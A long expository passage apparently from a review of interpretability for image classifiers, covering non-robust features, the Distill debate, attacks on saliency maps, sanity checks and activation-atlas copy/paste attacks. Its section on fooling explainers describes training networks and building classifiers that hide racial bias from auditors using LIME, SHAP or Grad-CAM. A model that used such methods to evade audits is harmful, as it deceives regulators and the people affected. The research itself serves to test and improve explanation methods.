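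### A training set whose labels look wrong

For the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image to make an ordinary network classify it as a chosen wrong class t, keeping the change within an L2 distance of 0.5. They then relabelled the altered image as t. In one version of the dataset, t was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, and because the changes were invisible, a person would see every bird labelled as a cat. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

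| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The shifted version is the harder test because every training image is labeled as something other than what it visibly shows, so a network that learned what birds look like would label test birds as cats and score close to zero. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. These perturbations contained little that predicted the label, and the new network learned the visible content.

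This result suggests why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on separate samples of photographs can learn the same faint patterns, and an attack on those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this dataset.

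### What a readable explanation would leave out

If a network relies on patterns that people can't see, a faithful explanation has to include them and will look like noise, so an explanation can only be readable if it leaves them out. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argued that nobody should expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves" as long as networks use such patterns. They were criticising the priors used in feature visualisation, and cited Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties and Olah's article as examples. Blurring the picture of a dog detector to clear away pixel noise may remove part of what the detector responds to. In their view, fixing this requires building human assumptions about which changes matter into training.

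They worked out a small case in which the conflict is exact. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and the best classifier answers by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Its input gradient is therefore proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Robust training under an L2 limit leaves the means as they are but replaces the covariance with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger.

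Suppose μ = (1, 0.2) and the two inputs have variances 1 and 0.01. The second input differs little between the classes, but it varies so little within each class that it predicts the label better than the first. The gradient is (1, 20), almost entirely along the second input, and its cosine with the line joining the two means is only 0.24. With λ = 10, the robust variances are 1.19 and 0.137, the gradient becomes (0.84, 1.46), and the cosine rises to 0.66. The ordinary gradient accurately describes the better classifier. The robust gradient looks more like the difference between the classes because the robust classifier relies less on an informative input.

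The experiments support the first half of the claim about explanations better than the second. They show that a network can learn from invisible patterns alone, but they do not measure how much an ordinary network depends on those patterns when classifying ordinary photographs. The attack strengthened each pattern until a network confidently predicted the wrong class, so the signal in the relabelled images may be much stronger than any in natural images. A pattern that is invisible at its natural strength can also still be described by other means, such as a frequency filter.

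### Leakage, and a gap in the definition

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports many successful replications and no failed ones. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were initially sceptical, both rebuilt the mislabelled datasets from scratch.

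Goh suspected that the new networks might be learning from faint traces of ordinary, visible features. The reply to his comment shows how this could happen with a two-class example, in which a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by at most 0.1. Relabelling the images at random brings the feature's correlation with the new label to zero. The attack then pushes the feature 0.1 towards the new label, and a network can learn from the small correlation this creates. If the labels are swapped instead, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9 after the attack, so the feature still indicates a cat despite the new label.

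In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leak by training a classifier on only the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could verify by calculation. Trained on the randomly labelled data, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet subset in the original paper, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Counting only accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing, the leak accounts for about a quarter of the effect, and more complex robust features might account for more. Trained on the shifted data, the same classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The shifted experiment therefore provides most of the support for the argument, and the higher figures for random labels deserve less trust.

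Goh's other comment concerned the definition. For a linear feature with weights a, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, split robust usefulness into two terms:

E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖\*/‖a‖_Σ

The first is ordinary usefulness, and the second is the attacker's limit ε times the size of the weights, measured in the dual of the attacker's norm, divided by the feature's standard deviation. He plotted a natural set of linear features for telling CIFAR-10 trucks from frogs and found no single one that was both useful and fragile. The high-frequency features were fragile but not very useful. Adding many weak, fragile features did produce one that was both useful and fragile, much as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues.

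A mixture of useful signal and noise can also meet the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though everything useful in it is robust. One example adds the strong input from that task to a pure-noise input of standard deviation 0.001, multiplied by 1,000. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of about 0.64, but a change of 0.06 to the noise input shifts the mixture by more than 40. The shifted-label experiment excludes this case, because an attack would flip only the noise, and a network trained on the result would attach the useful part to the wrong class. Goh and the MIT group agreed that the experiments were stronger than the definition, and that nobody yet had a better definition.

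### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that exploit one network's peculiarities and nothing else. He trained a target network f on CIFAR-10, along with ten networks of the same design from different random starts. An ordinary targeted attack steps in the direction that makes f answer t. His attack steps along

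−( ∇ₓL(f, x, t) + averageᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵢ, x, y) )

where the second term keeps the other ten networks on the correct answer y. He measured how often the examples fooled f and how often they fooled a freshly trained network. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with each kind of example.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples, correct labels | Same, shifted labels |
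|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled the target network almost every time, but they barely transferred to other networks, and a network trained on them learned only to match the visible content to the shifted labels. Such examples exist within the same limits as ordinary adversarial examples. A standard attack doesn't usually find them because its gradient also points towards real features of the target class. To get a dog classified as a plane, the attack might make the picture bluer.

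He also built a task with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier resists any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from forcing the network to memorise the wrong labels.

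Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and accepted both results. They wrote that removing every bug would still leave networks open to attack, because some attacks work through features that help classify new images. They had not meant that adversarial examples can never be bugs, although the title of their paper suggests otherwise. Nakkiran's examples did not transfer, and they took this as support for the link between transfer and shared features.

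Their reply goes further than the evidence in arguing that networks trained on the shifted data learn the invisible association better than the visible one. Their own experiment supports this, with 43.7% for the invisible association and 16.2% for the visible one, but Nakkiran's ordinary L-infinity attack gave the reverse, 23.7% and 40.4%. His networks still scored far above guessing on the invisible association, so the invisible patterns are there, but which association networks learn better depends on the attack and the set-up.

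### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace questioned whether the perturbations mattered. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to 63.1% test accuracy. He then kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers, without altering the images. A new network trained on this set reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be classed as an 8. A new network trained on the mislabelled pictures recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

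Wallace concluded that training on the mislabelled datasets teaches the new network what the first one had learned, a process called distillation, and that adversarial perturbations are only one way to do this. The new network's ability to classify is weaker evidence that the perturbations contain features of the data, because the labels also carry information from a working classifier.

Engstrom and colleagues answered that this kind of distillation restates their own hypothesis. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on its labels will learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. They added that if a new network needed only enough examples consistent with the first, Nakkiran's examples would have worked as well. This is a good answer because his images also carried the labels that the target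 network gave them, yet networks trained on them learned nothing about the correct classes. The source of the labels is therefore not enough to explain what a new network learns, which depends on the content of the perturbation.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks objected that the debate was too narrow. They saw non-robust features as one case of a familiar problem, in which networks rely on superficial correlations. They pointed to networks that learn from only the high-frequency part of photographs. Those patterns occur naturally, without an attacker strengthening them, so they fill part of the gap in the MIT group's argument about ordinary photographs.

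### Later tests

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides supervised classification. They rebuilt the robust and non-robust datasets and trained networks on them with methods that use no labels, such as filling in masked patches or removing added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, with a method that learns to match altered copies of an image, the robust data scored 0.791 and the non-robust data 0.433. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, diffusion models scored 0.861 with the robust data and 0.141 with the non-robust data, compared with 0.880 and 0.645 for ordinary supervised training.

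Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, comparable to a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images. The comparison fails because a planted pattern helps only on images that contain it, whereas networks trained on the mislabelled datasets could classify unaltered photographs. Training without labels also doesn't reward a network for detecting a faint pattern merely because it predicts the class. Their results do show that non-robust features carry little information about an image beyond its class, unlike features such as the shape of an ear.

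They also found that ordinary training on the robust dataset gave much less robustness than first reported when they used stronger attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this. In its reproduction, accuracy against attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel value was 61.6% after adversarial training but only 2.0% after ordinary training on the robust dataset. The second figure is far below the original 48% partly because the attack was larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, about seven times the original limit of 0.25. Crawford and colleagues also found that the filter had left some non-robust features in the robust dataset.

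Their main contribution was a way to sort individual adversarial examples. They trained four more networks of the same design as the target and measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average output. They then divided that change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack changed the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would. A value near 0 means the attack exploited a flaw in the target alone, which they called an adversarial bug.

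The two kinds responded differently to random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. With small perturbation limits, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs, but above a threshold most attacks changed shared features. Adversarial training both protected against bugs and made features harder to change, so its benefits are not evidence for the feature account alone.

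This sorting assumes that anything that fools similar networks is a feature of the data, but five networks with the same design and training set could also share a mistake. Crawford and colleagues checked the assumption by confirming that networks also don't learn anything useful from training on examples that don't transfer. They expect real attacks to lie on a spectrum between the two kinds.

### Texture and shape

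The best-known account is that ordinary networks rely on texture rather than whole objects. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported this bias in 2019 in networks trained on ImageNet. According to Ilyas and colleagues, that work introduced a version of ImageNet without texture information, and resistance to certain image corruptions improved. Together with the outlines that Tsipras and colleagues saw in the gradients of robust networks, this suggests a simple picture in which ordinary networks use texture and robust networks use shape.

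However, texture and fragility are different properties. A leopard's coat is a texture, but people see it easily, and a tiny change to the pixels doesn't remove it. Testing a model on corruptions such as noise also differs from testing it on an attacker's perturbations. The 2025 comparison of robust accuracy with measures of human-like vision found that robust accuracy was most closely linked to selectivity for texture, the opposite of what the simple picture predicts.

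Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting, provides similar evidence. It worked well with an older network design called VGG but failed with ordinary ResNets. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, the remaining comment in Distill, got it to work with a robust ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then measured how far a small perturbation can move each layer's activations, relative to the usual distance between images. The first layers of VGG were almost as stable as those of the robust ResNet, and it was the stable layers that transferred style well. Since brushwork is largely texture, robust networks seem to keep textures, in a form closer to what people see.

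### Observations that separate the two positions

Several facts fit either account. Adversarial examples could transfer between networks because the networks share features, or because similar training leads them to make the same mistakes. Adversarial training lowers accuracy, which may be because it removes useful features or only because it restricts what a network can fit. Either account could also explain why gradients are more readable after robust training. A third explanation is that the vulnerability comes from superposition, in which features share directions inside the network.

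The case for bugs rests on Nakkiran's examples and his black and white squares. They show that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern, and that flaws specific to one network lie within the same small distance of most images as the features do. Crawford and colleagues add that the smallest successful perturbations often exploit such flaws, so a search for the error nearest a given photograph may well find a bug.

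The case for features rests on the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on perturbations made by standard attacks on a different network learns to recognise unaltered photographs, which it could not do if the perturbations exploited only flaws peculiar to the attacked network. This result holds across network designs and in independent replications. Finding perturbations from which a network learns nothing useful required adding an extra term to the attack. The evidence therefore favours features as the main source of the perturbations that standard attacks find within the usual limits on perturbation size, with bugs as a real and separate weakness.

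The dispute affects how researchers should treat noise in saliency maps. If the noise marks a bug, they can smooth it away without losing anything the network needs to classify ordinary images, but if it marks a useful feature, the smoothed map omits part of the reason for the network's correct answers. In the MIT group's experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 percentage points, which roughly indicates how much fragile features add once a network has learned the robust ones. That figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary network uses a fragile feature where a robust one would have worked. In those cases, a readable explanation could identify the right object but give the wrong reason for the network's answer.

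## Attacks on explanations, and the tests that followed

Until 2017, researchers mostly judged a saliency map by whether it highlighted what a person would point to. That year, two groups began testing explanation methods the way security researchers test classifiers, by looking for changes that should not affect an explanation but do.

### Changing the map while keeping the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left a network's labels alone and attacked its saliency maps. For an image x with map I(x), they looked for the perturbation δ that solves

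maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label

where D measures how much two maps differ. They tried three versions of D. One lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses. The search is the repeated gradient-sign attack of 2016 with a new objective, run for 300 steps.

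The three-pixel network shows how such an attack can work. For the image (0.9, 0.3, 0.31), the second unit's sum is 0.02, barely above zero. The score is 2.26 and the saliency map is (3, 3, 4), so the third pixel matters most. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 and lowering the third by 0.01 lowers the sum to −0.01, which switches the unit off. The score rises only slightly, to 2.32, but the map changes to (2, 4, 2), so the second pixel now matters most.

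Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three explanation methods on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a reference image and the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. The attacks changed the explanation maps far more than random noise did, and integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the map's highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck.

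Random noise of 8 brightness steps per pixel also changed the maps, leaving less than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels in place. That figure overstates what a viewer would notice, because the noise barely altered the maps' overall shape.

The researchers also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by finding the training images that affected it most. They altered 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers with a single step like the fast gradient sign method. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers to roses.

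To a first approximation, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear classifier has no second derivatives, so nobody can attack its map, although its labels can be easy to attack. The labels and the map can therefore be fragile independently of each other. For a score S = g(w·x), the perturbation δ = ε·sign(w) changes each pixel's importance by the fraction

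ε·‖w‖₁·g″(w·x)/g′(w·x)

This resembles Goodfellow's explanation of ordinary adversarial examples, since ‖w‖₁ tends to grow with the number of inputs. It explains only part of the effect, because every pixel's importance changes by the same fraction, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Changing the ranking takes several units, as in the three-pixel network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that most changed the map was usually nearly perpendicular to the one that most changed the prediction.

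### Curvature as the cause

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can reproduce almost any map chosen in advance. With h for the map, hᵗ for the target map and g for the network's outputs, they minimised

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The second term keeps all the class outputs nearly constant, which is stricter than keeping the label. Gradient descent can't minimise this directly, because the gradient map of a network with a cut-off at zero stays constant until a unit switches. Both groups therefore replaced the cut-off with a smooth curve, softplus, during the search and tested the finished image on the original network:

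softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β gives a curve close to the original corner. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods. In one example, the attack gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. The attacks changed no labels, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

Their explanation starts from all the images that receive the same score as x, which form a surface in the space of pixel values. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but if the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns with it. For a gradient n scaled to length 1, they proved that

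‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·d(p, p₀) ≤ β·C·d(p, p₀)

where λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby, d the distance between the two images along the surface, and C a constant that depends on the weights. In the three-pixel network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and the attack crossed a crease.

A smaller β rounds off the creases, so Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the map with β at about 1 and leaving the classifier unchanged. This gives the two three-pixel images almost identical maps, (2.04, 2.56, 2.54) and (2.04, 2.58, 2.54). In their experiments, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images and also made direct attacks on the smoothed method harder. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, protected about as well but typically needed 10 to 50 times the computation. The drawback of smoothing is that the map now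 describes a smoothed network. Neither smoothed map equals (3, 3, 4) or (2, 4, 2), the exact gradients of the network that classifies the images.

### Unstable explanations and unfaithful ones

An explanation is unstable if a small change to the input alters it greatly, and unfaithful if it misdescribes what the network does. Ghorbani and colleagues had demonstrated instability, but they pointed out that this does not mean the saliency methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the attack. The two saliency maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two inputs. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) concluded that new explanation methods would not be enough and that the models had to improve.

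*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found some support for this. Replacing a network's cut-offs and maximum operations with smoother functions made its explanations more reliable as measured by infidelity, which is how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input.

The reply is a defense of the gradient as a measurement, but people use saliency maps to answer broader questions. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. A map that describes only how the network responds to invisibly small changes in the image is a poor guide to that decision, even if it is exact. Stability doesn't guarantee a useful map either, because a method that returned the same grey square for every image would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about the network.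 Testing faithfulness requires changing something that the explanation should or should not depend on, and checking whether the explanation changes accordingly.

### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how images were encoded without changing what the network computed. They added a constant m to every input and replaced the bias b in each first-layer unit with b − w·m. The two changes cancel, so the activations, outputs and gradient stay the same. In their example, a digit classifier took pixel values from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1.

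The plain gradient passed this test, but a method called gradient × input failed it. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value to estimate how much the pixel contributes to the score. For the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), it gives (1.5, 1.2, −2.4). After a shift of −1, the pixels are (−0.5, −0.6, −0.4) and the method gives (−1.5, −1.8, 1.6). Every sign has flipped, although the network treats the image exactly as before.

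Integrated gradients passed or failed the test depending on its reference image. A black reference passed because it shifted along with the data, but a reference of all zeros stayed fixed and failed. When the researchers added a pattern of checkered boxes instead of a uniform shift, both references failed. They also used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that made the cat appear in the explanation of a handwritten digit. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the data vary, was unaffected by all these shifts.

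These failures occur partly because a pixel's contribution is ambiguous without a reference value, and after the shift zero no longer means black. Normalising the data would prevent these failures, but Kindermans and colleagues warned that other transformations could still cause problems. The problem extends beyond pixel encodings. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that explanations based on different measures of distance between data points may not be interchangeable, even when the classifiers perform similarly, and recommends that researchers report the measure they chose.

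### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested explanations by changing things they should depend on. They reasoned that if a map looks the same after random numbers replace the network's weights, it can't be showing what the network learned. Goodfellow was a co-author, as was Justin Gilmer, who later took part in the Distill debate on adversarial examples.

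In the weight test, they randomised a network's weights layer by layer, from the output downwards, and compared each new map with the original. They ran this test on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

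| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Sum of the last convolutional layer's channels, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each unit on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop multiplied by Grad-CAM | Failed |
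| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradient or average gradient, multiplied by pixel values | Signs changed, but the picture looked similar |

The three-pixel network shows how Guided Backprop can miss a change in the weights. The second unit has an output weight of −1, so its gradient is negative and the method sets it to zero. The map is (2, 4, −2), and it would be the same if that weight were −100.

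After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the gradient × input and integrated gradients maps, but the rank correlation between the original and randomised signed maps had fallen to zero almost at once. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the photograph shows up in the map whatever the gradient is.

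The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the convolutional design. In a network with one layer of 3 × 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even filters with random weights produce outlines. A viewer who sees a bird's outline may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

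### What the randomisation test can establish

Researchers soon used the test as part of their evidence for new methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and another method to compare the gradients of all the class scores, and this change is enough for both to pass. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports a pass on weight randomisation and also uses a remove-and-retrain test, which deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and measures how much worse a newly trained classifier performs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies weight randomisation to a more recent kind of image classifier and finds that the classifier's maps change greatly.

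Critics found several ways the result could mislead. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the result depends on the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both reasonably show the digit. They made pictures that paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It therefore passed the sanity check, and they saw no reason on this evidence to prefer the plain gradient to it.

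Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring. One common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero. A method that outputs only noise would therefore get an excellent score. The gradients of ordinary networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they did so well.

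Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should sometimes change little when layers of the network are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should stay blank in the map even when the upper layers are randomised. In a ResNet, shortcuts carry activations around each block of layers, so randomising one layer can leave the class scores largely unchanged, and a faithful explanation should then change little too.

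They compared the results with an occlusion test, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. In this test, Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking under randomisation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that the conclusions for images did not carry over directly to text.

None of these critics disputed that an explanation must depend on the network it explains. A method that fails a test of this dependence is suspect, but the espresso pictures show that the dataset may have caused the failure, and the noise example shows that a useless method can pass.

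### Models built to mislead explainers

Randomisation destroys a network's accuracy. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, kept the accuracy and changed the explanations. They imagined a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex, and who would rather hide this from a regulator than fix it. The developer continues training the network on

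classification loss + λ·(distance from the desired explanations)

Heo and colleagues trained image classifiers so that their explanation maps highlighted the edge of the picture, dropped the pixels that had ranked highest, or shifted away from their original centre. They also tried to swap the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture. They did not modify the images, and the effect carried over to photographs not used in training.

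The attack meant to suppress the top pixels in Grad-CAM maps succeeded on 96.0% to 99.9% of 10,000 test photographs across three networks, by the paper's own threshold. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to between 73.0% and 75.9%, depending on the manipulation. Swapping the explanations for the elephant and the fire engine worked well on one network and almost never on another. Grad-CAM had passed the sanity checks, so a method can respond to random weights and still misrepresent a network that someone has trained to fool it.

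The manipulation might have changed how the networks made decisions, in which case the new maps could have been correct. Heo and colleagues checked this on one network by perturbing image regions in order of their importance according to each map. The regions in the original map still mattered as much as before, while those in the new map mattered less than random ones, so the new maps were unfaithful. The researchers also manipulated an adversarially trained network without losing its robustness, so resistance to attacks on the label does not guarantee a faithful map. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and a visually convincing result lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 percentage points.

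*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a mathematical reason why such manipulation is possible. A function's values on the manifold of real data don't determine its derivatives in directions that leave the manifold, so those derivatives can take any values. In the earlier two-input example, the second input was zero for all real data, so changing its weight from 5 to 500 would change the saliency map without changing any prediction on real data.

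LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, need no gradients. They alter an input many times, record the model's outputs and fit a simple linear model to them. The weights of the linear model then serve as the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that the altered inputs rarely look like real data. They built a classifier e from three parts:

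e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased classifier, ψ is a harmless one, and a detector trained on real and altered inputs chooses which one to use. One test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The biased classifier predicted reoffending from race alone, while the harmless one used an invented feature unrelated to race. A real defendant gets a decision based on race. When an auditor runs LIME on that decision, nearly all of LIME's queries go to the harmless classifier, so the explanation names the invented feature. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP no longer flagged race as important. Researchers were still looking for a defence in 2025, when *SHLIME* studied the same attack using the same court data.

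Feature visualisation has the same weakness, because an optimised image is also unlike real data. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues made working networks produce arbitrary visualisations by adding circuits that respond differently to photographs and optimised images. They thanked Olah for his comments on the work.

A network built to deceive a visualisation method shows only that the method can fail, and few researchers study sabotaged networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined ordinary networks, and found that these process visualisations very differently from photographs. Even in an ordinary network, a picture may strongly activate a unit through a path that photographs seldom activate.

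## Using interpretability tools to predict how a network can be fooled

If a tool shows what a network relies on, its user should be able to predict mistakes that nobody has seen yet. For example, the second unit of the three-pixel network responds most to the third pixel and counts towards class B, so someone who knows this should expect brightening that pixel to push the answer towards B. Adding 0.15 to the pixel does change the answer from A to B. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups ran this kind of test on image classifiers.

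An ordinary adversarial attack is poor evidence that the attacker understands the network, because the attacker can use the gradient to find the change without knowing why it works. These researchers therefore made many of their changes by hand, often by pasting part of one natural photograph into another, which they came to call a copy/paste attack. Natural photographs also avoid the weakness that Geirhos and colleagues found in optimised images.

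Researchers usually report the share of photographs on which a chosen change fools the network, but seldom how many other predicted changes failed when they tried them. Without that number, readers can't tell how often predictions made with the tool are right.

### Noodles, baseballs and activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of a whole layer. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and kept the list of activations at one random position in each. An algorithm placed these lists on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and used feature visualisation to draw an image for each average.

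They also estimated how much a list of activations h counts towards a class with score s:

h · ∇ₕs

In the three-pixel network, the activations h are (0.7, 1.1) and the gradient of the score with respect to them is (2, −1), so the units contribute 1.4 and −1.1 to the score. This calculation is exact for the last layer before the scores, but it is an approximation for earlier layers because it treats the rest of the network as linear.

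To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the images by the difference between their contributions to each. The images for frying pans and woks were mostly as expected, but noodles also appeared on the wok side. They suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. If so, adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan should make the network classify it as a wok.

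"Activation Atlas" compared how an image classifier recognises grey whales and great white sharks, and found a detector in the network that responded both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's label to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

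They then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. About two in five labels changed to the predicted class, and about half did when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the pasted objects were not just covering the evidence for the original class. OpenAI, which did the work with researchers at Google, reports that noodles fooled the network 45% of the time and that some other human-designed changes succeeded up to 93% of the time.

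The noodles reveal a correlation in the training data, while the baseball reveals a detector that responds to two different things. The noodles worked less often, but OpenAI considered them more interesting because the same kind of correlation can lead to unfair or biased decisions.

Carter and colleagues cautioned that not every comparison reveals such a patch, that some of the atlas's images have no effect, and that they had tested only one network. The 45% therefore measures how widely one good guess applied, not how often an atlas leads to good guesses. Adversarial patches made by optimisation also work much more reliably than those found with the atlas. Still, the researchers only knew to look for these mistakes after seeing the atlas.

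### Logical descriptions of units

Network Dissection gave each unit the single label that fitted it best. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with single labels, keeps the ten that best match the regions where the unit is active, extends each with another label, and repeats. Suppose people have marked 400 pixels as water, 300 of them blue, and a unit is active on only the 100 that are not blue. By Network Dissection's measure, "water" scores 100/400 = 0.25, while "water AND NOT blue" scores 1.

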